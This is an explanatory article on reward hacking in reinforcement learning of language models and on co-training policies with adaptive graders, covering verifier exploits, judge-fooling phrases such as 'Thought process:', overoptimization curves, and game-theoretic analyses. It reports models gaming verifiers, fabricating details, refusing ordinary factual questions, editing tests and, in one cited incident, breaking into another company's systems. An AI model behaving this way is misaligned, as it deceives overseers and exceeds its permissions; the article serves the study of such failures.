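# Arms races between AI policies and the graders trained against them

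## Policies, graders and the exploits between them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn language models that have already learned to predict text into systems that follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write working code. The score nearly always simplifies what the developer wants, and the system tends to find ways of scoring well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can respond by continuing to change the scorer or the training tasks while the system learns. The two sides then develop against each other, as in an arms race, and it is an open question whether such a race ends with a score that stays sound under further training.

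### How a score changes a policy

The policy is the system being trained. Given a situation, it assigns a probability to each possible next action, and its many numerical parameters determine those probabilities. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe how a language model fits this scheme. The situation is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and a finished answer is a long sequence of such choices.

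In a training step, the policy randomly samples several answers to one prompt, and a grader, meaning whatever assigns the reward, scores each answer. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. In the widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), each answer i is weighted by its advantage, A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ, where R_i is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one answer out of sixteen passes, its advantage is about 3.9, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success most strongly, whether it is a real solution or a trick.

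The updated policy then writes the next batch of answers. That batch contains more of whatever the last update made more common, so the next update has more of it to reinforce.

Over many steps this can carry a policy a long way from the model it started as. Many developers add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution over outputs away from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. In the form given by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training maximizes

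E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the grader's score for output y on prompt x, E is the average over prompts and sampled outputs, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that without this penalty, a policy can slide into gibberish that a flawed reward model scores highly.

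### Three kinds of grader

The developer cares about the true reward, which is how good an output really is, but training uses the proxy reward, which is the number the grader gives. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise of this method, that with a good proxy, raising the expected proxy reward should also raise the expected true reward. An exploit is an output with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. Each of the three common kinds of grader has its own exploits.

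The simplest grader is a test program, or verifier, which compares a final answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied one that checks logical rules. The prompt describes toy trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to state a general rule, for example that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The verifier checks that the submitted statement gives the right label for each of these trains. A model can therefore pass without finding a general rule, by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, whose training relied on verifiers, sometimes did this, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did.

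That comparison alone would prove little, since these models differ in many ways. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence with a training experiment that put two copies of one base model through the same pipeline with different verifiers. The habit of listing labels grew only under the lenient verifier. The stricter one renamed the trains before checking, so a list of the old names failed. Code verifiers can have the same problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier that runs only the visible tests can reward a program that does not implement the function at all.

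Many tasks have no checkable answer, and for these developers often train a reward model. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against two such networks, neither of which checked facts, and then asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, novels, towns and other things that do not exist. One reward model, built on Qwen3, scored invented specifics above honest uncertainty, and the policies trained against it made up details in 97% to 100% of cases. They had done so in 83% and 95% of cases before this training, so much of the problem was already there. The other reward model, built on Llama 3.2, favoured displays of diligence. Policies trained against it fabricated details in only 17% and 30% of cases,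 but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

The remaining kind of grader is a language model that acts as a judge. It reads the output, often alongside a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had to decide whether the policy's response agreed with a reference solution. The responses shrank to phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept marking them correct. In later tests, the words "Thought process:" alone earned a pass 60% to 90% of the time from this judge and from Llama 3 70B. Stronger judges of the same period were much harder to fool. On one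 of the five benchmarks, the most successful of ten such strings fooled Claude 4 in 4.1% of cases.

### The over-optimization curve

Early in a training run, a policy can usually raise its score most easily by giving better answers, so the proxy reward and the true reward rise together. Later, the policy typically finds exploits, and the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls.

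To draw this curve, an experimenter needs some measure of true reward, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the humans and called its score the gold reward. Its verdicts on pairs of answers served as training data for smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and policies then trained against the proxies. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the formula

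R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β has nothing to do with the price in the KL penalty). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and about the same α, so their peaks came later and stood higher.

Gao and colleagues trace the shape of the true-reward curve to two kinds of error. If the proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, some answers would score highly partly because of the noise. True reward would then rise less than the proxy score, but it would never fall. For it to fall, the grader must make systematic errors far from its training data. Their example is a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It keeps favouring length, and the policy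 keeps adding it, well past the point where it helps.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the KL penalty had no effect on the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away sooner, so it worked like ending training early. The paper warns that this finding may be sensitive to the algorithm's settings.

The same curve appears with current models and graders. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to a separate set of hard health questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed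 to 72%. That decline was only a few points, but on science questions the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can also be wrong, though a constant bias would only shift its curve up or down. An error that changes as the policy changes could produce the decline, and Yang and colleagues say that their test cannot exclude one.

The downturn is common but not inevitable. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, so picking the top-ranked answer does no harm. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies hacked ordinary judges severely, but with judges that reason before scoring, the gold score rose along with the proxy. In the reward-model experiments of Wang and colleagues, which used a KL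 penalty, the gold reward leveled off without falling. Between 41% and 66% of the policies' gain in proxy reward had no counterpart in gold reward, so the exploits were mostly wasted effort and did little damage. With a looser penalty, the gold reward declined slightly.

Whether correctness improves also depends on how common the exploit is at the start. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) simulated a simple learner whose verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. When exploits made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, correctness improved along with acceptance. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. They also built an extreme case in which a small language model had to replace a string of digits and the verifier checked only the last two. The model ended with 99.4% of its answers accepted and 2.2%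 correct. Its prompts contained a wrong answer with the right ending, and the model had practised copying it before reinforcement learning started. The case therefore shows how far acceptance and correctness can diverge, but it doesn't estimate how often they do.

The grader stayed fixed throughout all these runs. Yang and colleagues use the term "stable target" for a criterion that rewards answers in the same way at every step. Suppose a rubric requires a well-organized answer on every prompt, and the policy learns to open with a tidy bulleted summary. The trick then earns reward on every prompt, and each later update strengthens it. Moya and colleagues find the same feedback in the mathematics of the update, where exploits affect the parameters in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. A growing share therefore tends to speed up its own growth, and a fixed grader does nothing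 to counteract this.

### What can be made to adapt

The obvious response is to change the grader. In the train example, someone notices the lists of labels and rewrites the verifier so that it renames the trains first. With a learned reward model, the equivalent is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the model. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that do this continually, including coding setups in which the unit tests change along with the policy that writes the programs.

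Another possibility is to leave the grader unchanged and add a critic, a model trained to expose faults in the policy's outputs before the grader judges them. The critic might point out that a proposed rule mentions train 0 by name, which a hurried grader could miss. In debate, a related method, two models argue opposing sides to the grader.

The tasks can change too. A generator of training environments produces new problems in response to what the policy can do, and a shortcut that works only on familiar problems then stops earning reward. Some of the generators that Zong and colleagues describe adjust difficulty to the policy's success rate, and others turn its failed attempts into new tasks.

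Training two learners against each other is older than any of this work on language models, and three fields have long experience with it.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, come from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator network G turns random noise z into, say, an image. A discriminator network D receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. The two pull one quantity in opposite directions:

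min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image. In practice the algorithm alternates, with k updates of the discriminator for each update of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator corresponds to the policy and the discriminator to an adapting grader, one with a supply of genuine examples to learn from.

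Adaptive environment design changes the tasks a policy trains on as it learns. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the developer leaves some features of a simulated world open, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and an adversary network fills them in. An adversary rewarded simply for making the agent fail could build mazes with no way to the goal. So a second agent, the antagonist, attempts the same maze as the agent in training, the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so it gets no reward for a maze that neither can solve. This difference estimates regret, the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the policy's own.

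In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself. The rules decide who won, and the result is the reward, so the grader is exact and never changes. The opponent improves whenever the program does. AlphaZero, the program behind *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned this way, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how one design worked for chess, shogi and Go. Other systems keep a pool of opponents. AlphaStar, which plays a real-time strategy game, trained its main agents in a league with their own past versions and with exploiters, agents that target the main agents' weaknesses.

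An arms race between a policy and its grader requires both to keep changing. A developer who repairs a verifier once and then trains against it has a better target, but still a fixed one. If the verifier instead keeps changing in response to what the policy submits, each side's update changes what works for the other. For example, once the verifier renames the trains, listing labels by train name no longer earns reward, and the policy's updates begin to favour whatever still passes. That may be the real rule, or it may be another description that singles out each train without naming it. Either way, the verifier's next revision starts from there.

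## The argument that co-training produces a robust reward

A developer who keeps revising the grader while the policy trains usually hopes to end up with a robust reward, meaning a grader under which even a strong new optimizer scores highest by doing the task well. The optimizer has to be new because the old policy has habits from its training and may not use an exploit that a fresh learner would find.

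Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, supply a definition that makes the idea exact. They call a proxy reward r̂ misspecified if

J_r(π*_r̂) < J_r(π*_r)

Here J_r(π) is the average true reward that policy π earns, π*_r̂ is a policy that maximizes the proxy, and π*_r is one that maximizes the true reward. A proxy is misspecified if maximizing it earns less true reward than maximizing the true reward directly. A robust reward keeps this shortfall at or near zero for every policy that maximizes the proxy, because nobody controls which of those policies an optimizer will find.

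### Robust rewards, good policies and accurate graders

Co-training can produce a well-behaved policy while leaving the grader exploitable, if the policy has never tried the exploits. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025), calls such good behaviour metastable. Suppose a coding policy could pass every test by editing the test file. This is simpler than solving the problems and works on nearly all of them, so a policy that solves them honestly will switch to editing the file if it explores enough.

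A grader can also be accurate without being robust. Researchers often check a verifier by measuring how often it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed test set. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that this agreement rate describes a verifier whose errors nobody has searched for. A verifier used as a training reward must also have no region of wrongly scored inputs that a search can reach. A judge that errs on one answer in ten thousand looks nearly perfect on a test set. If that one answer is a stock phrase, like the "Solution" that Zhao and colleagues' judge kept passing, training can make it the policy's only answer.

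Conversely, a robust reward can be quite inaccurate. Suppose three answers to a question have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a grader scores them 2, 0 and 1. The grader ranks the two worse answers in the wrong order, but it still scores the best answer highest, so an optimizer that can produce that answer gets the highest score by doing so. A weaker optimizer that can produce only the other two would learn to give the worst one. Robustness therefore depends on what the optimizer can do as well as on the grader.

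### The five premises

The optimistic argument for co-training needs five premises.

1. Truth: the developer corrects the grader from an anchor, a source of trusted labels, and the anchor recognises exploits.
2. Search: training finds the exploits that a later, stronger policy would find.
3. Retention: a repair covers the whole class of exploit, and later training does not undo it.
4. Settling: the joint updates of policy and grader come to rest.
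5. Resting place: where they rest, honest work (as the anchor judges it) earns more than anything else the policy still tries.

If all five hold, a strong new optimizer gains nothing by cheating. Co-training has already found any exploits the optimizer might discover, the anchor has labelled them, and the grader still scores them low. The updates have stopped, so there is a final grader, and honest work scores higher under it than the remaining options.

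An imagined translation service shows what each premise contributes. A policy translates letters from Finnish into English, a language model scores the translations, and the developer corrects the scoring model using labels from people.

The argument requires labels to be true, and they may not be if the people labeling translations from Finnish can't read Finnish. The policy writes a fluent English letter with invented contents, and they label it a good translation. Even if training has found this trick, the grader has permanently learned the labelers' verdict, the updates have stopped, and the letters that labelers approve of earn the most reward, a new optimizer would still learn to invent letters, since that is easier than translating. The difference between honest work and cheating enters training only through the labels, so more searching cannot make up for labels that miss it. In their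 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn of the extreme case, where a grader and a policy that adapt to each other without outside labels can collapse into shared shortcuts.

Suppose the service now has bilingual readers who would spot any false translation. They can only label what they are shown, which is why the argument needs Search. For example, suppose the grader gives full marks to any letter that ends "This translation deserves full marks". If the policy has never written that sentence, no reader sees it and the flaw remains. A later policy that can reason about how graders work then writes the sentence and gets full marks for any letter.

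Next, suppose the policy finds that sentence during training and the readers condemn it. The developer retrains the grader to reject it. No search can list every possible wording, so the repair has to generalize to wordings the grader hasn't seen. A grader that rejects those exact words may still reward "Please award the top score". Even a broad repair can be lost over time. Once the policy gives up the trick, the grader trains for months on letters that never contain it and may stop rejecting it, which is a failure of Retention. The problem looks solved because the policy no longer tries the sentence, but a new optimizer could use the exploit again.

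Co-training may never settle, even if the grader recognises every trick. Suppose the grader has the budget to compare only half of each translated letter with the Finnish original. An honest translation earns 1. A letter with one invented half earns 2 if the grader checks the honest half and −2 if it checks the invented one. If the grader starts by checking the first half, the policy invents the second, so the developer moves the check there. The policy then invents the first half, the check moves back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Whenever the developer stops, the grader is checking one fixed half, and a new optimizer will invent the other. A good equilibrium does exist, in which the grader picks the half at random, so that inventing earns 0 on average, less than the 1 for honest work. The updates never reach it because each one overcorrects for the last batch of letters.

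Training can also converge on a useless reward. If the policy writes only invented letters, the readers rightly label them all bad, and the grader learns to give every letter zero. The grader now agrees with the readers on every letter it receives, so its corrections stop. The policy earns the same reward for everything it writes, so its updates stop too. The grader can no longer be exploited, but it would also give a faithful translation zero, so a new optimizer would have no incentive to produce one.

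### Who makes the case

The idea is about as old as GANs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests turning the reward function into an agent that looks for situations that the learning system rates highly but a human rates low. It adds that this agent would have to be more powerful "in a somewhat subtle sense" than the one it checks, but doesn't define that sense.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues turn a similar idea into a procedure. A person writes a proxy reward, and a policy optimizes it. People then compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and a neural network learns a correction g to add to the original reward:

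r̂_(t+1) = r̂_proxy + g_t

The cycle then repeats, and every past comparison stays in the training data. Optimizing before each comparison serves Search, and keeping the comparisons serves Retention. The procedure relies on the hope that a reward producing terrible behaviour may need correction at only a few points.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a result for small problems with a finite number of states. If a variant of the algorithm deliberately compares policies that might still be the best one, its average shortfall per round from the best policy keeps shrinking. The proof assumes that the true reward of a course of action is a linear function of features the algorithm already knows, and that people's choices follow the true reward with some random error. The result depends heavily on the known features and the rule for choosing comparisons, neither of which is available when a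 language model writes free text. With known features, the grader can learn from one label about all behaviour that shares them, so a repair is broad. The rule for choosing comparisons takes care of Search.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, makes the fullest recent case. It starts from the problem that any set of tests or criteria leaves out some of what the user wants, because people often cannot state all their expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. The paper argues that verifiers that scale give up either coverage or resistance to gaming. Unit tests are fairly hard to game but check only a small part of the user's intent, while language-model judges capture more of it but are easier to exploit. Human experts do well on both counts but cannot review as many answers as training requires.

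On this view, a verifier guides the policy until the policy learns to exploit it or its scores stop distinguishing between good answers. A better verifier restores the guidance until one of these happens again. The Qwen Team built one loop of this kind for agents that repair software. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of the policy's recent attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or set off a monitor, and looks for new shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. Recurring shortcuts go onto the monitor's list, and the next round of training penalizes them. The list is a simple form of Retention. Truth depends on the judgement of another AI model.

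The paper concludes that verifiers must evolve along with the models they train, but it doesn't promise that this will produce a robust reward. It calls a perfect verifier unrealistic and describes verification as a horizon that recedes as the policy improves, so it abandons Settling. The remaining argument is for constant revision, which may keep a policy good for as long as the revisions keep up. That argument gives no assurance to a developer who stops revising and starts a new optimizer against the last verifier. The paper's future directions still include a loop that regularly updates the evaluator as the generator improves.

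*The Verification Horizon* also calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained optimization of an imperfect objective, and cites *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) in support. That paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving every policy the same score. (A proxy that is neither always exists if the developer is choosing from a finite set of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains.)

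The word "inevitable" overstates the theorem, which does not exclude a robust reward. Robustness is a weaker requirement than unhackability. The grader that scored three answers 2, 0 and 1 is hackable, since moving from the middling answer to the worst one raises its score, but it still gives the best answer the highest score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* remarks that developers might not care about hackability among policies with low proxy reward, because a good learning algorithm would not end up with those policies.

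The Qwen Team also bases its argument on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A verifier can avoid this limit by accepting only programs that come with a proof of correctness, but it will then reject some correct programs. Somebody also has to write down what the proof must show, so unstated intentions remain a problem.

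### Millidge's objection

Millidge's 2025 post also proposed a GAN-like setup. One model would learn to cheat on problems the developer had made unsolvable, and a second would learn to detect the cheating and then supervise the real policy. The post listed possible failures, including unstable training, cheating by the real policy that looked different from the practice examples, and a lack of honest solutions to learn from. These problems threaten Settling, Search and Truth.

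By August 2026, Millidge expected adversarial training of this kind to work for a time but eventually fail. Millidge's objection starts with a simpler remedy, adding a learned monitor to a verifier. The policy then maximizes the sum of the two scores, which is still one imperfect reward. The monitor makes it harder for the policy to depart from the honest solution. But as policies take on longer tasks in more complicated settings, there are more ways to get around the monitor, and stronger optimizers are better at finding them.

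Co-training applies as much optimization to the grader as to the policy, but Millidge thinks the grader would still lack information. The policy can get unlimited reward signals by trying things, while the grader learns what people want from a limited stock of human labels. In ambiguous cases, there may be no correct answer for the grader to use.

Millidge's own proposal resembles a court system. If a task is impossible or the verifier is broken, the policy can appeal by submitting evidence that a separate verifier can check and an estimate of the appeal's chance of success. Its reward for the appeal depends on the estimate's accuracy. The main verifier writes new tests aimed at the policy's weaknesses and draws on an archive of past exploits that the policy cannot access. After the task, the policy earns a separate reward for truthfully reporting any cheating. A stronger verifier settles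 disagreements between this report and the main verifier, and people decide the hardest cases. Random audits cover episodes in which neither the policy nor the main verifier reports a problem. Millidge would train a new model on the policy's labelled attempts and release that model instead of the policy, so that users can ask for honest attempts.

Millidge admits that all this still amounts to a more complicated reward function, and somebody has to check the highest verifier. The aim is only to make cheating much harder than doing the task.

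A defender of co-training can reply that this aim is a robust reward for optimizers up to some strength. The combined reward can be imperfect and still have its maximum in the right place. The disagreement is then over whether graders can keep pace with the policy, and the serious difficulty there is the shortage of information. In an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, a commenter writing as one of its authors argued that every exploit reveals a part of the user's intent that nobody had put into words. If so, people only have to judge the cases that the policy turns up, rather than describe everything they want in advance.

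That answers Millidge where people can recognise an exploit once they see it, as with an edited test file, but it does not help readers who know no Finnish. Millidge hopes that checking work is easier than producing it, which would let a grader with little information resist exploitation by a policy with much more. The Qwen Team start from the opposite observation, that for coding agents producing a complex solution has become easier than reliably verifying it. If they are right, Truth will be harder to satisfy as policies improve.

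Many current failures are simpler than that. Millidge describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, apparently given a task whose files were missing, broke into another company's systems to look for the answer. Any language model asked to judge this would have called it wrong, but the training did not pass such a judgement to the verifier.

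## Nash and Stackelberg versions of the game

Two of the five premises, Settling and Resting place, concern where the joint updates of policy and grader come to rest. Game theory describes several kinds of resting point, and exploits survive at some but not others. These resting points are all defined in terms of the best response, the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a fixed strategy of the other player. A policy that trains for a long time against a frozen grader ends up near a best response to it.

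A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. A Stackelberg equilibrium adds an order of play. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, foreseeing the best response of the other player, the follower. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, write the leader's problem as

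min over x₁ of f₁(x₁, r(x₁))

where x₁ is the leader's strategy, f₁ is its cost and r(x₁) is the follower's best response to x₁. At a Nash equilibrium each player instead treats the other's strategy as a constant.

### One inspection game, three outcomes

Suppose a grader can either check a policy's answer or accept it unread. Honest work earns the policy 0.6 on average, because honest attempts sometimes fail. An exploit earns 1 if the grader accepts it unread and 0 if the grader checks it. The grader loses 0.1 for each check and 1 for each exploit that gets through.

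Neither player can settle on a single habit. If the grader never checks, exploits pay more than honest work. If the policy always exploits, checking costs the grader less than letting the exploits through. If the grader always checks, honest work pays more, and against an honest policy every check wastes 0.1. So both players have to mix. Let c be the share of answers the grader checks and e the share in which the policy exploits. Then

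policy's reward = 0.6 + e(0.4 − c)

grader's loss = 0.1c + e(1 − c)

At the Nash equilibrium each player must be indifferent between its two options, since otherwise it would drop the worse one. If the grader checks a fraction c of answers, an exploit earns 1 − c on average, which equals the 0.6 for honest work when c is 0.4. If the policy exploits a fraction e of the time, the grader loses e on average when it skips a check and 0.1 when it makes one, so e must be 0.1. The grader therefore checks 40% of answers and loses 0.1 per answer on average, while the policy keeps exploiting 10% of the time.

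Harsher punishment doesn't lower that exploit rate. If a caught exploit earned −1, the grader would need to check only 20% of answers to keep the policy indifferent, but the policy would still exploit 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on the grader's payoffs. Reducing the grader's loss per check to 0.01 would lower the exploit rate to 1%.

In the Stackelberg version, the grader commits first. If it commits to checking 41% of answers, an exploit earns 0.59 on average and honest work earns 0.6, so the policy's best response is never to exploit. The grader then loses only about 0.04 per answer, from checking. If it commits to 39% instead, an exploit earns 0.61, the policy always exploits, and the grader loses about 0.65 per answer.

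The commitment also works only if the policy can't tell which answers the grader will check, though it may know the checking rate. If it can tell, it exploits the 59% that go unchecked, and the grader loses about 0.63.

If the policy leads, it can commit to exploiting just under 10% of the time. At 9%, a check takes 0.1 from the grader's payoff and prevents an average loss of only 0.09, so the grader's best response is to stop checking. The policy's payoff is then about 0.64, more than it can get in either of the other games.

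| Order of play | Answers checked | Exploits | Policy's reward | Grader's loss | New policy trained against the frozen grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 40% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.1 | Earns the same either way |
| Grader leads | Just over 40% | None | 0.6 | About 0.04 | Works honestly |
| Policy leads | None | Just under 10% | About 0.64 | Just under 0.1 | Always exploits |

Only the grader-led game ends with a robust reward. A developer who tracked only the exploit rate would see about 10% both at the Nash equilibrium and when the policy leads, even though the grader accepts everything in the policy-led game.

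### Which training procedures match which order

A developer who fixes and publishes a reward before training starts makes the grader the leader in a Stackelberg game. The policy trains toward a best response, and the grader doesn't react. Leading helps only if the developer foresaw that response. The lenient train verifier that Helff and colleagues studied was also a leader, and the best response to it included listing the label of every train. A deterministic verifier has the same weakness as the translation grader that reads one fixed half of each letter.

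Retraining the reward model nearly to convergence after each policy step reverses the order. The policy becomes the leader, because the reward model is always close to a best response to it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this arrangement for iterative RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which developers keep retraining the reward model on people's comparisons of the current policy's answers. The usual policy update doesn't use the leader's position, because it treats the reward model as fixed and so ignores parameter steering, the policy's influence on the reward model's future parameters.

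When both sides take small steps at the same time, neither leads. If one side learns much faster, it becomes the follower, because it can adapt to whatever the slower side does. A developer who updates the grader very quickly to keep up with the policy therefore gives up the leader's advantage.

Which player moves first doesn't always matter. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) explain in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, both orders give the same value if the payoff is convex in the minimizer's choice and concave in the maximizer's. Payoffs rarely meet that condition when the players are neural networks. The inspection game isn't zero-sum either, because checking an honest answer lowers the grader's payoff by 0.1 without raising the policy's.

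### Why gradient steps can miss all three

Gradient training moves each player a small step in the direction that currently improves its own score. In the inspection game, the policy's reward rises with e at the rate 0.4 − c, and the grader's loss falls with c at the rate e − 0.1. Each rate depends only on the other player's behavior. Exploits fall while checks are above 40%. Once exploits drop below 10%, checks fall too, and when checks drop below 40%, exploits start to rise again. The pair cycles around the Nash equilibrium without getting any closer.

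Slowing the grader down doesn't by itself produce the grader-led outcome. Suppose the policy reaches its best response before each small step the grader takes. While the checking rate is above 40%, the grader sees no exploits and lowers the rate slightly at each step. Once the rate drops below 40%, the policy always exploits, and the grader's next step raises the rate nine times as much as each reduction lowered it. The rate therefore hovers around 40%, the policy exploits on about one step in ten, and the grader's average loss is 0.1. To reach the grader-led loss of 0.04, the grader would have to anticipate that lowering the rate below 40% brings the exploits back.

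Fiez and colleagues build that anticipation into the leader's update. The leader follows the total derivative of its cost,

∂f₁/∂x₁ + (∂f₁/∂x₂)(dr/dx₁)

where x₂ is the follower's strategy and the second term is the effect that reaches the leader through the follower's response. The leader also learns more slowly than the follower. For zero-sum games, they prove that the only stable resting points of this procedure are Stackelberg equilibria, in the local sense that no small change helps the leader. Ordinary simultaneous steps lack this guarantee and can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria. In experiments with GANs, the leader's update removed the rotation and often reached a good solution at learning rates that can make simultaneous training cycle.

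The guarantee is weaker for games that aren't zero-sum, where the procedure converges to stable points that may not be Stackelberg equilibria. The guarantee also requires the follower's best response to change smoothly, but in the inspection game that response jumps at 40% from always exploiting to never exploiting. A KL penalty on the policy would smooth the jump.

Jin and colleagues show that gradient training can have trouble even in simple zero-sum games. Let x be the grader's setting, y the policy's, and f the policy's gain from exploits, which the grader minimizes and the policy maximizes. Take

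f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

The point (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, because if y stays at 0, the grader can lower f by moving x in either direction. But if the grader moves first and the policy responds, the policy's best choice is y = 5x/2. Then f becomes 21x²/4, which is lowest at x = 0, so the grader should choose 0. Jin and colleagues call such a point a local minimax point, meaning that y is locally best for the maximizer given x, and x is locally best for the minimizer once y has readjusted nearby.

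Whether training reaches (0, 0) depends on how fast x and y learn. In the limit of very small steps, they circle (0, 0) forever if they learn at equal speeds, spiral in if y learns faster, and spiral out if x learns faster. Some games have no Nash equilibrium in fixed strategies. For example, in f = sin(x + y), every point where both slopes are zero is a peak for both players or a trough for both, but an equilibrium must be a trough for the minimizer and a peak for the maximizer.

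Jin and colleagues prove that if the maximizer learns far faster than the minimizer, every stable resting point is a local minimax point, apart from some degenerate cases. Their result does not guarantee that training will stop, and they note that the combined update of two players may not be the gradient of any single function, so training can go in a loop. In *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) found that gradient algorithms often fail to reach minimax points once the degenerate cases are included.

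### What prover-verifier games establish

The clearest theorems about the order of play concern a grader that judges arguments. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a trusted but limited verifier with a powerful prover. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sees the question and sends the verifier a message, and training rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct.

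A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Soundness is similar to robustness in a reward, because it covers every possible prover, including ones that training never produced.

Anil and colleagues compared eight setups, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn the question. Their theorems assume that the verifier can play some complete and sound strategy.

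If the verifier commits to a strategy before it learns the question, and the prover then responds, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound pairs of strategies. A verifier with an unsound strategy could always do better by switching to a sound one, because the prover's best response would then be to send correct proofs.

If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies simultaneously, before learning the question, the complete and sound strategy pairs are still equilibria, but so are some useless pairs. For example, if the verifier ignores every message and the prover sends noise, neither gains by changing strategy alone.

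If the prover commits first, good protocols are no longer equilibria. The verifier can adapt to whatever the prover does and get at least half of a balanced set of questions right, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone". If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy, it can adopt the rule that returns the right answer to that question, without learning anything from the messages.

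Anil and colleagues didn't train the verifier as a leader in their experiments, because the derivatives that account for the prover's response take a lot of computation. Instead, they alternated ordinary gradient steps, with five verifier steps per prover step in one task. They prove that simultaneous gradient descent finds the right protocol in a toy problem with a single bit, where the prover can't send the token that means "yes" when the answer is no. That restriction makes the problem much easier than judging text, in which a prover can write anything.

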